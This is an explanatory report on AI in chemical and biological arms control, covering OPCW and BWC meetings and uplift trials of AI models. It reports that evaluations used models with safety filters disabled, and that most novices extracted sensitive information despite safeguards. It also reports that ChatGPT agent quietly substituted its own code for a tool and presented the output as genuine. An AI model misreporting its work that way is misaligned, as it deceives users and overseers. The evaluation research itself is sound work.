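So "not yet" summarizes the critics' case better than "never", as Blum had already conceded in the title. The two sides disagreed more about what to do. The team wanted companies to adopt codes of conduct and control who could use their models, universities to train computing students in ethics, and a hotline for reporting suspicious work. Von Csefalvay thought such rules would hamper honest researchers without slowing down a determined government. He is probably right about governments, which can train their own models. His argument is weaker for small groups, which depend much more on what others make available, though they are also the least able to make use of a list of molecules.

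Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins published a one-page follow-up letter in the same journal in July. Its title, *A teachable moment for dual-use*, described the experiment more modestly than most headlines had.

### Was it a turning point?

People who work on AI and weapons often treat the experiment as the moment when arms control officials began to pay attention to AI. That is true at least in the sense that officials wanted to hear about it. Ekins lists a meeting with the White House's science and national security staff in March 2022, the month of publication. In June he spoke in Paris to the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates export controls on materials and equipment useful for chemical and biological weapons. The OPCW workshop in The Hague was the same month, and in September he returned to Spiez.

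These invitations are evidence of curiosity, but a turning point would require more, such as a government or treaty body doing something it would not otherwise have done.

The Hague workshop brought the experiment directly to the people who advise a treaty body. The Scientific Advisory Board organised the workshop with the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), the world body for chemists, and Ekins was the first invited speaker. The list of participants in Saeed and colleagues includes 16 members of the 25-seat board, which was then preparing its survey of science for the review conference of May 2023.

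The workshop's conclusions also resemble what Ekins and his co-authors had asked for in March. The participants wanted more discussion with AI ethics institutes, more training to help scientists recognise possible misuse, and guidance that would build on The Hague Ethical Guidelines, a set of principles for responsible chemistry that the team had recommended as a model. They added that more security around the software "may be appropriate". The team seems to have influenced the workshop directly. The conclusions are not binding, however, and the first was that chemists should concentrate on developing the positive uses of AI.

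Most of the programme was about those uses. Seven invited speakers covered subjects including crop protection, the chemical industry's environmental footprint and better ways to run reactors, and only Ekins focused his talk on misuse.

The workshop would also very likely have happened without him. The OPCW and IUPAC had signed a cooperation agreement in 2016 and touched on AI at their Rio workshop in 2017. The board also had to give governments a new survey before the next review conference, whatever happened in Spiez.

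The underlying worry was not new either. The Japan Times pointed out that about ten years earlier, researchers at Northwestern University had shown that an algorithm could suggest ways of making known warfare agents from unregulated ingredients. That work never became nearly as famous, but it arguably matters more to a treaty than a list of hypothetical molecules, because it concerns agents that work and the controls meant to keep people from making them.

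The experiment revealed no obvious legal gap in the CWC for its parties to fix. A government that wanted the treaty to control the software as well as the chemicals would have had to propose new rules, and a list of untested molecules was a weak basis for doing so.

The journal and the company made the clearest practical changes. The journal withheld technical details it would normally have wanted to publish. The company, which had not licensed its generator to anyone, promised to restrict access to any models it offered to outsiders in future. These precautions were sensible, but von Csefalvay's objection applies to them, because the team had built its generator on methods already available in free software.

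*Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, a paper of July 2026, examines whether withholding sensitive chemical data could serve as a safeguard. It opens by noting that over the past two decades the vast majority of attention to dual use has gone to biology and powerful AI rather than chemistry. This suggests that the toxic-molecule experiment, although the most famous in the field, did not change the direction of arms control.

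The experiment did give diplomats a concrete example. Before 2021, those who raised AI at a treaty meeting had to talk about trends. Afterwards, they could take one minute to describe what a real company had done, with a specific number and timeframe. This probably made it easier to get the subject onto agendas, and the OPCW's advisers examined design tools much more closely in 2025. But many people learned an exaggerated version of the experiment.

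### The conferences since

The organisers of Spiez CONVERGENCE were among the calmer commentators. Brackmann and colleagues called the experiment a wake-up call but also asked readers to see it in context. When 3D printing was new, the organisers had seen participants worry that people would evade export controls by printing equipment for making weapons, but by 2022 the technology had not developed as participants had first feared.

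They were more struck by how quickly genetic data could be turned into a working virus. In early 2020 a Swiss laboratory had a working copy of the virus that causes COVID-19 only 33 days after its genetic data appeared in a public database. The laboratory made the copy to help research, and the public data also let companies start on vaccines almost at once. Brackmann and colleagues thought that the risk of misuse becomes relevant only when building a pathogen is easier than finding it in nature, or when someone wants to alter it. Even so, the Swiss work went much further than the drug company's 2021 experiment, which produced only a list of predictions.

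The fifth conference followed in September 2022, only a year after the fourth. According to Spiez Laboratory, Fernando Arias, then Director-General of the OPCW, opened the conference and afterwards visited the laboratory.

Another conference took place in 2024. At the usual interval, the next would be in autumn 2026, but as of March 2026 Spiez Laboratory's page about the series gave no date. An older description of the series mentions only the implications for chemical and biological arms control, while the current page adds international export control regimes. This addition fits the organisers' concern, voiced in 2018, that files and data would matter more and shipments of equipment less, since export controls can, at least in principle, cover software.

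The biological treaty has more to gain from these meetings than the chemical one, because it has no scientific board of its own. Brackmann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, without a permanent review of the life sciences, this work depended entirely on initiatives by individual governments, of which Spiez is a good example. UNU-CRIS, a United Nations University institute, has since suggested using the conference to help put the proposed science advisory mechanism of the Biological Weapons Convention into operation. This would take little to start, because the network of scientists and officials already exists, but it would leave the treaty relying on a meeting that one country organises and the treaty's parties do not control.

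## 2022–2023: AI at the two review conferences

The pandemic pushed the review of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) from 2021 to the end of 2022, less than six months before governments reviewed the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in May 2023. The timing makes the two conferences easy to compare, and 137 governments took part in each. The chemical treaty's scientists gave their governments a long analysis of AI, with recommendations, while the biological treaty had no scientists of its own to write one. Neither conference agreed on anything about AI, but the lack of agreement mattered much less for the chemical treaty.

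### What reached the biological conference

The last round of BWC expert meetings, in 2021, included one on science and technology. As in earlier rounds, governments could not agree on any outcome. They called the meetings "an important forum" in the *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) and regretted that the meetings had produced no consensus. Anything an expert said about AI in 2021 therefore had no official standing a year later. The chair of the science meeting did produce a concept note and a chart, which Japan submitted to the review conference.

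The treaty's small support unit prepared a background paper on new science and technology, but governments had told it to compile the paper from whatever they submitted. Any government could submit a passage on AI, but if none did, nobody was responsible for noticing the omission.

Governments also submitted 65 working papers, and none has AI in its title. The titles are weak evidence about the contents, since a paper on new biology could easily include a paragraph on machine learning, but they suggest that no government thought AI needed its own paper. Britain wrote about how scientific advances had affected the response to COVID-19. Iran wrote about the "urgent need" to make advances in biology available to developing countries. China and Pakistan promoted a set of guidelines for scientists' codes of conduct.

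Several governments were more interested in how the treaty should get scientific advice. Switzerland proposed an advisory process and Russia a scientific advisory committee. Canada and Germany explored different ways to organise a review, and North Macedonia drafted terms of reference and rules of procedure. Russia and several Western governments all wanted some kind of science body, even though Russia was accusing the United States and Ukraine of illegal military biological work at the same conference.

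### A final document without AI

A committee of all the delegations went through the treaty article by article in 11 meetings but failed to agree. On the last day, 16 December, the delegates also failed to agree on a draft Final Declaration. Earlier conferences had used their declarations to record how the parties understood each article, so a sentence on AI would naturally have gone there. The delegates did adopt an account of the proceedings and a set of decisions about future work. CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) describes this outcome as "consensus by deletion" combined with "consensus by deferral", because the parties left the hard decisions to a new Working Group.

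The adopted text does not mention AI. Its closest reference is an instruction that the next review should consider "new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention", which covers AI along with every other relevant technology. The omission does not show that governments judged AI harmless, because the decisions do not name any particular technology, not even gene editing, to which governments had given a special session in 2018. The delegates had also written their papers before most of them could have tried a chatbot like ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on the third day of the conference.

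### The Working Group and its two mechanisms

The main result was the Working Group on the strengthening of the Convention, which is open to every party. Its task is to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures", on seven topics:

- international cooperation and assistance
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
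- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- assistance, response and preparedness if someone uses biological weapons
- organisational, institutional and financial arrangements

The reference to legally binding measures touched on an old dispute, because Cuba, among others, wanted to restart the protocol talks that had collapsed in 2001. The parties worked around this by adding that the new group neither replaced nor changed the mandate of the group that had negotiated the protocol. They reached the overall agreement after three weeks of intense debate and late-night meetings, according to Mackby and Katakam (2023) in *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*.

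A US government statement, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*, welcomed the group as an "expert-led process" and a step forward, but acknowledged that the document left out some American proposals. "Expert-led" is a generous description, since governments send the delegates and each government has a veto. If the group divided its 15 days a year evenly among the seven topics, science would get about two days.

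The conference also decided "to develop with a view to establishing" two mechanisms, one to review science and technology and advise the parties, and another to support international cooperation under Article X. The Working Group was to recommend how to set up both. This wording commits the parties to working on the mechanisms but does not create either of them. The text does not specify how many people would sit on the science body, who would choose or pay them, or whether they could pick their own subjects. A body that needed all the parties to agree before it looked at AI would be much less useful than one that could start without their approval.

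The two promises came together because BWC review conferences work towards a single final document, which, according to CBW Events, means delegates need a balanced package. CBW Events also describes Article X, which covers access to the peaceful uses of biology, as part of a bargain in which states give up biological weapons without giving up the benefits of the science. The non-aligned states had proposed a cooperation committee, and a package with a science body but nothing on cooperation would probably have failed.

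Under this arrangement, a dispute over cooperation or verification can also delay the science body, so a government can block scientific advice without having to argue against it.

The parties urged the Working Group to finish as soon as possible, "preferably before the end of 2025". It would then report to the next review conference, or to a special conference if the parties asked for one.

### What the chemical treaty's scientists wrote

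In June 2022, the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board held a two-day workshop on AI-assisted chemistry, which it followed with one on industry trends at a chemical plant in Antwerp. The board returned to the question of misuse that September and concluded that it would always be hard to balance freedom of research against security, according to the *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Sixth Session* (2022). It also asked the Director-General to consider another workshop on emerging technologies. The members had no national positions to defend, but they still needed consensus, so at the same session they went through every recommendation in their survey for the review conference to make sure that they all agreed.

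The OPCW published the survey in February 2023. In it, the board called AI "a highly disruptive cross-cutting technology" and devoted 23 paragraphs of the annex to computing in chemistry, including its possible misuse.

The board's view of toxicity prediction changed most. In 2012 the limits of test-tube data had reassured it. Now it wrote that AI was quickly replacing methods that had been state of the art in 2016, and that newer models could predict how a substance harms the body without laboratory tests, with many examples "performing exceptionally well". The board was much more confident than Connor Coley, who warned about unfamiliar molecules at its own workshop.

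The board cautioned that regulators still trusted the older models more, and that limited data on organic reactions held back programs that plan how to make a compound. But those programs were also improving. Researchers had previously catalogued about 500 examples of one useful kind of reaction sequence, and a new algorithm had found more than 46,000.

The board gives the toxic-molecule experiment one short paragraph, which omits the company's name and the number of molecules. In the paragraph before it, the board describes a model that predicted the toxicity of more than 10,000 variants of chemicals recently added to the treaty's schedules. The board presents this model as useful for defence, because such predictions could guide protection and decontamination after an attack. The two techniques are closely related and differ mostly in what the predictions are meant for, so it would be hard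 to write a rule for software that forbade one and allowed the other.

About two months after the BWC conference ended without mentioning AI, the board warned the chemical treaty's governments that advances in several fields, including AI, could help people make organisms and toxins better suited to an attack. It wrote that the same advances could also help people make vaccines and other countermeasures. It called for wide discussion leading to an international system of governance for technologies where chemistry and biology meet.

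### The recommendation and the reply

The board recommended that the OPCW "closely monitor" the use of AI in chemistry and consider its risks and opportunities. On the risks, it said the organisation's staff should examine how easily and quickly someone could find new toxic compounds or new ways to make them, and whether robots could automate both design and production. It said AI might also strengthen inspections, speed up the search for medical treatments and help industry to use fewer toxic chemicals.

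This clearly went further than in 2018, when the board had recommended watching AI without mentioning any danger. It was still only a recommendation to monitor and consider, with no deadline. In the same survey, the board recommended that the Director-General consider a temporary working group on chemicals that act on the central nervous system, and it suggested another on chemical profiling, which uses impurities to trace where a chemical came from, but it did not ask for one on AI. The members evidently considered AI important, but not yet as pressing as some older problems.

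OPCW Director-General Fernando Arias answered in *Response to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2023), dated the same day as the survey. He supported the board's recommendations, found the spread of AI "particularly striking" and noted the risks "with concern". He called on the board to monitor AI "with renewed interest", explore what it could do and "identify specific opportunities for the Secretariat", the OPCW's staff.

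The board had told the staff to consider the risks, but Arias passed the monitoring back to the board, whose members have other jobs and had met in person only twice in 2022. The only specific thing he asked for was a list of opportunities. This may not mean he put opportunities ahead of risks, since the request was a single sentence and he had described the risks immediately before it. But that priority would fit the OPCW's habit, at least since 2017, of thinking about AI first as something that could help inspectors.

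### How the chemical conference ended

Governments spent almost a year preparing for the conference. The OPCW's *Report of the Chairperson of the Working Group* (2023) lists 22 preparatory meetings, including one on science and technology at which the board gave a presentation. Britain submitted a paper on how the merging of scientific fields affects the relationship between the CWC and other treaties, and Ghana responded to it. As in Geneva, none of the governments' papers has AI in its title.

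The conference met in The Hague from 15 to 19 May 2023, and the board's chair, Günter Povoden, briefed the delegates on the survey and its recommendations. The delegates failed to agree on a final document. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC Review Conference Fails to Achieve Consensus*, Russia and Syria blocked the text because they objected to any mention of Syria's use of chemical weapons. The European Union (2023) said it could have accepted, as a package, the draft prepared before the conference, and blamed the failure on "a very small number of delegations", including Russia's.

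The conference's chair blamed the failure, the second in a row at a CWC review conference, on a lack of time. The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF 2023) argued that more time would not have changed the outcome. This seems right, because a few more days would not have persuaded Syria to sign a statement that it had used chemical weapons on people.

The treaty's rules allowed the delegates to vote, and they did elect vice-chairs by secret ballot that week. The OPCW's *Report of the Fifth Special Session of the Conference* (2023) records that Lithuania and North Macedonia won two seats that Russia had also sought. But CBW Events notes that review conferences by practice seek consensus, although the annual conferences have voted on matters of substance. The delegates adopted only a factual report of the proceedings.

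Nobody blocked the text because of AI, but any language on AI in the draft lapsed with the rest of it. Governments neither endorsed nor rejected the board's recommendation.

### Who could act without a consensus

The recommendation survived because it did not depend on the conference. The board had addressed it to the OPCW and its staff, and Arias had accepted it three months earlier. The treaty says the board exists to enable the Director-General, "in the performance of his functions, to render specialized advice". Timperley and colleagues had shown delegates this wording in 2018. Arias could ask the board for more work, hold another workshop or set up a temporary working group, as the OPCW did for AI in 2025. None of these steps required 193 governments to agree first on a text about Syria.

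The failure still mattered, because agreed language would have given the work political backing and made it easier to ask governments for money. The board had also asked governments to make their own scientists more aware of misuse, but the Director-General could only encourage them to do so. Any new duty for the parties would have needed their agreement.

The chemical treaty has a scientific advisory board largely because it has inspectors. According to The Trench, its negotiators first accepted verification, including in parts of the chemical industry, and then realised that they would have to keep up with the science. The BWC's negotiators created no inspectorate, so they never had the same practical reason to create a board.

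In 2023 the BWC had no official comparable to the Director-General who could commission an independent study of AI for the treaty. Governments had to negotiate the creation of an advisory body under the treaty before they could get advice from one. The Working Group missed its 2025 target. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that the support unit circulated the seventh revision of the group's draft report on 27 August 2026.

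## 2023–2026: what tests of AI models show about help with weapons

While governments argued over who should give them scientific advice, researchers outside the treaty bodies began measuring whether AI models help people make weapons. The first sizeable studies, published in January 2024, compared people's written plans. In the summer of 2025, a research group put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks. Around the same time, AI companies began treating some of their models as possibly dangerous. Almost all of this work concerns biology. The findings date quickly because companies release new models during the months it takes to run and publish a study.

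### Two studies of 2023 models

RAND, an American research organisation, and OpenAI published their studies within weeks of each other. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) recruited 15 groups of three people to play attackers planning a biological attack. Some groups had a chatbot and others had only the internet. The RAND team concluded that the chatbots of the time gave the planners no measurable advantage.

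OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a test of GPT-4, which the company had released in March 2023. The 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone completed five written tasks covering the stages from the idea for a weapon to its use. The specialists who graded the answers did not know which participants had used AI.

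On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that groups of this size could easily have differed by as much by chance. The experts' larger gain could be due to their expertise or to the version of GPT-4 they used, because OpenAI gave them, but not the students, a special version that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The company also learned that published information about dangerous agents was easier to find than it had expected, which leaves less for an AI model to add.

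OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift". That March, Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both studies were too limited to be treated as conclusive and should be used mainly to design better ones. This was good advice, because the OpenAI sessions lasted no more than five hours and the GPT-4 that participants used could not browse the web or run analysis tools. Eighteen months later, OpenAI was selling a model that did both.

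Neither study included any laboratory work. Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory that also does biological research, pointed this out about the GPT-4 tests when it announced a project with OpenAI to study how newer models might help non-experts. Both studies are now out of date, and a delegate who cites them is citing evidence about models from 2023 and skill at writing plans.

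### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do hands-on laboratory work in biology. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 39 four-hour sessions. The participants were mostly undergraduates, half of them studying biological subjects, and none had more than two weeks' practical experience with the main techniques.

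Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers set the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

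The main measure, registered before the trial, was how many people completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). Across all participants, the groups did not differ significantly on any individual task either.

The AI group did better at growing cells: 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of the comparison group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant. AI users also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people start and make more progress, but seldom to finish.

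The participants' records suggest why. Models gave useful instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA, another core task, they often proposed the wrong sequences and materials, and novices did not recognize the errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI users came to think less of the help they were getting, while participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

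More than half of the trial's novices without AI also managed to grow cells, which specialists had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher because it takes sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells. This result complicates the argument that tacit knowledge is a barrier. However, assembling DNA and producing the virus proved much harder than the specialists had predicted.

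### What nine successes can tell us

Hong and colleagues had planned their study on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, or about 14 and 31 people. Only nine people did, five in the internet group and four in the AI group. With so few successes, chance could greatly affect the comparison. If three more AI users had finished, the AI group would have led by 7 to 5, a ratio of about 1.4 instead of 0.8.

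The trial's failure to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none. The ratio between the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them. The team calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have detected it only about 36% of the time.

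The team also combined the results from all five tasks in a single statistical model that allowed for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one above by coincidence.) The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%. The team did this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the measure registered in advance.

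The statistical model's estimate for the core sequence as a whole was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This is lower than 1.4, so it would be a mistake to multiply 1.4 by itself for each stage of a project. Applying the 1.32 estimate to the internet group's 6.6% success rate suggests, roughly, that AI would lead to 21 more successes among 1,000 novices with the same equipment, with an interval from 20 fewer to 89 more.

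The trial does not indicate how many people would try or how much harm one success could do, so it cannot show that AI is safe or that it is dangerous. It does make it much less likely that mid-2025 models could turn ordinary students into competent virologists, because many more than four of the 77 would then have finished. Hong and colleagues think their results probably rule out an average gain of more than about 2.6 times on a typical task.

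The laboratory conditions were easier than those of a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The team supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and it never asked participants to join the separate tasks into one project. But the novices worked only four hours a day, could not study at home and could not ask another person for help, whereas a determined group might spend a year on the attempt.

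### Four times better on a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month as the laboratory trial, reported a very different result for models of the same generation. The team gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet.

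The comparison with experts probably favors the novices slightly, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The participants also knew whether they had AI. But these limitations probably don't account for an effect this large. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not making full use of them.

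Both results can be right, because only the laboratory trial tested whether people could put the models' answers into practice. Roughly 95% of the people in that trial did not finish the laboratory tasks, and someone who passes the written test may still be among them.

Developers rely on screen tests partly because they can repeat one on every new model within days, unlike an eight-week laboratory trial. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Such tests can show that a new model has more knowledge than the last one, but not how much of that knowledge a person could use in practical laboratory work.

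### Why the trial does not speak for 2026

The novices started with the models available in June 2025. They got access to GPT-5 partway through, on 7 August, and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. The trial was a year old when the Biological Weapons Convention's Working Group met in Geneva in August 2026. As of early October 2026, nobody had published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

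Models have clearly improved since. On a test of diagnosing problems in virology experiments, experts average 22%, while Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 56%. But this is weaker evidence of danger than it may seem. The team running the laboratory trial picked its 2025 models partly for their strong results on the same test, and the novices using them still did not get to the end of the core tasks. Novices using a higher-scoring model may not either.

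There are better reasons to expect a larger effect from newer models. Wrong DNA sequences were one of the things that held the AI group back, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems specialised in biology make fewer such errors. People are also getting more used to working with AI. The team warns against using its results to estimate the worst that the most capable models could do. I would guess that the gain for 2026 models is somewhat above 1.4, but nobody has measured it.

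### How the companies rate their own models

A company about to release a model cannot wait for a laboratory trial, so it has to use the evidence it already has to decide which safeguards to apply. The ratings record those decisions.

OpenAI uses the rating "High" in biology and chemistry for a model that could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm. On 17 July 2025 it applied the rating to ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate software for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the product, says that the company did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could give such help. OpenAI chose the rating as a precaution, because a series of small improvements had brought its models to the edge of the threshold. It gave the same explanation in August when it released GPT-5. Fortune (2025), which reported that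 ChatGPT agent was the first OpenAI product to receive the rating, made a stronger claim than the system card, telling readers that the rating meant the model could help novices create known biological or chemical threats.

The test results behind the decision were mixed. ChatGPT agent beat the average human score on virology troubleshooting, but so did older models. It did worse than the median scientist with a doctorate on open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols. Seven outside experts spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it would most help graduate students who had laboratory experience, and that its mistakes could still delay a semi-experienced person by months.

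Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already taken a similar step with Claude Opus 4. It added stricter protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because, it said, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would give such help to people with a basic scientific education. Opus 4 was also one of the models in the laboratory trial, where novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than novices without it. That result does not contradict the company's statement, because a trial with nine successes could not rule out the danger.

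By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons, and a model crosses it if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having crossed the first threshold, though it acknowledged that it was hard to be fully confident. It concluded that the model had not crossed the second, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It expected Mythos 5 to speed up well-resourced expert teams working on a new biological weapon and materially improve their chances of success.

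The most striking evidence came from a harmless exercise in protecting crops from disease. Six biologists each worked with someone skilled in using AI. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease did better than all three teams with one. The graders estimated that the plans, which took 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six teams is a very small sample, and the plans were not carried out, but a model that makes up for a lack of specialist training is close to what the second threshold describes.

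However, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 rarely produced truly new ideas. It also made over-optimistic plans and sometimes identified a flaw in a request but proceeded anyway. In a separate trial, five teams of three used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had at least one critical gap. The company could not test whether any of the model's biological designs would work.

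Anthropic responded by releasing the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with filters that pass risky biological requests to an older model. It reserved the unfiltered biological abilities for vetted users. It later treated Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 models too. As Anthropic gives more of its models this rating, outsiders can learn less from it about any particular model.

### Marking one's own homework

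AI companies have information that nobody else has, because they can test a model before its release, remove its safeguards and see how customers use it. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). But "could support" also covers much legitimate research, and outsiders cannot check whether the blocked work was legitimate.

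Each company also sets its own threshold and judges whether its model has crossed it. Its incentives are mixed, since a low rating makes release easier and a high one advertises the product's power. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a website that tracks company policies, records that Anthropic changed the wording of its higher threshold. The earlier version covered help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one covers whether a model can replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but its finding that Mythos 5 probably speeds up expert teams would arguably have been harder to reconcile with a verdict of "not crossed" under the earlier wording.

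*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's next model, agrees with the company that the model probably falls short of the higher threshold, but has reservations about how Anthropic reached that conclusion. Anthropic relied heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and one automated test may have given the model too few computing resources to show what it could do. Anthropic had let outsiders examine the model for some other dangers, but disclosed no independent check of the chemical and biological findings. The reviewers had only the published evidence, so their agreement gives the company's conclusion some support but does not verify it.

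A rating is therefore useful to a treaty delegate as a warning, but it is a poor measure of the danger. Ratings cover current models, which the laboratory trial does not. However, "High" or "CB-1" can mean either that a company has found a danger or only that it has failed to rule one out, and a reader has to check the details to learn which.

### Viruses designed by AI

All of these studies tested language models. Some of the most important evidence about design tools came from a team at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. In September 2025 they reported using AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory. Such viruses do not infect people, and doctors hope to use them against bacteria that resist antibiotics.

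This work went further than the toxic-molecule experiment of 2021 because it showed that AI can design a whole working virus, though a very simple one. It did not show that AI can design a virus that harms people, which would be much more complicated. The developers of the underlying model had deliberately left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. The team consisted of experts with a laboratory, so the work has little bearing on what novices could do and is more relevant to concerns about experts.

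General language models are also getting better at design. In July 2025 testers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, asked ChatGPT agent to use a biological design tool. It failed to install the tool, wrote a substitute and presented the output as if it had come from the real one. Less than a year later, Mythos 5 took a test of predicting and designing genetic sequences, which 57 people from the top of the American job market had also taken. Its average score on the prediction part beat 90% of theirs. The tasks were different, so the results don't measure the rate of progress, but a user may soon need much less skill to get a usable design.

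### How little there is on chemistry

Delegates in The Hague have far less test evidence on chemical weapons than delegates in Geneva have on biological weapons. Nobody appears to have published a chemical counterpart to the trial with 153 novices. OpenAI gives its models a single rating for biology and chemistry, but it concentrates on biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and uses the results as an indicator for both. Those results are a poor guide to chemical risk, since a model can be good at diagnosing a failed virus experiment and bad at chemistry, although concentrating on biology may be a sensible way to spend a testing budget.

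All five automated tests that Anthropic ran on Mythos 5 for these risks were also biological. Its evidence on chemistry came from tests involving people. Expert testers rated the model's help at or near the level of a specialist, higher than the typical rating in biology. In a separate trial, seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reported a significant advantage for those with AI, and moderate uplift overall. Each chemist in the comparison group accounted for a third of that group's result, so one unusually weak or strong chemist could skew the comparison.

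The trial also ended with plans, which Anthropic judged plausible on paper but limited by untested assumptions and by scale-up problems the model could not solve. The model made mistakes in basic chemical arithmetic, and trained chemists would have had to carry out its instructions. Critics of the 2021 experiment described much the same obstacles. The outside reviewers counted only three experts who had assessed Mythos 5.1's help with chemical weapons.

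## 2023–2024: the first treaty meetings devoted to AI

The OPCW's advisers covered AI as one technology among many in a survey published in February 2023. In October 2024, a three-day conference in Morocco was devoted to AI.

ChatGPT is the most likely reason the treaty bodies began devoting meetings to AI. The design tools that worried people in 2022 were for specialists, but diplomats could try a chatbot themselves and easily imagine a terrorist doing the same. Officials from five disarmament agencies spoke about new technology at the United Nations in October 2024. One worry, according to C4ISRNET's *Leaders wrestle with a potent mix* (2024), was that language models might help terrorists or rogue states find instructions for chemical weapons.

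Governments were also discussing AI elsewhere, notably at the summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The OPCW (2025) later described its own steps as a response to concerns its members had raised "in recent years".

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) still had no scientific advisers, so a network of science academies held a trial run of the advisory body that governments were negotiating.

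### One day for all of science

The BWC Working Group met five times between March 2023 and December 2024. AI was not among its seven topics, so the natural place to raise it was under science and technology. The first session dealt with organisation, because the review conference had not settled many details of how the group would operate (BWPP, *The BWC Working Group*, 2023).

For the fourth session, in August 2024, CBW Events' *Assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII* (2024) lists three days on helping countries after a biological attack, one on science and one on international cooperation. One day is very little time to cover all of modern biology, even without AI. Delegates also had to listen to Russia's allegations about Western "biolabs", which SIPRI reports continued in every forum on biological weapons in 2023.

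The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*, the record of the academies' rehearsal, notes that the use of AI to design proteins had already received attention in BWC meetings.

However, the timetable divided the discussion of AI. Governments worried about misuse could raise it on the science day, while those that wanted access to the technology could raise it under Article X, the treaty's promise of peaceful cooperation. These concerns are hard to separate in practice, because a restriction meant to keep a model from an attacker may also keep it from a public health laboratory in a poor country.

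### A rehearsal in Trieste

On 27 and 28 February 2024, scientists met in Trieste, Italy, to simulate the treaty's future science body, using AI as the test topic. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of 150 academies, ran the exercise with the US National Academies. The partnership invited 38 participants from 32 countries and 20 online observers.

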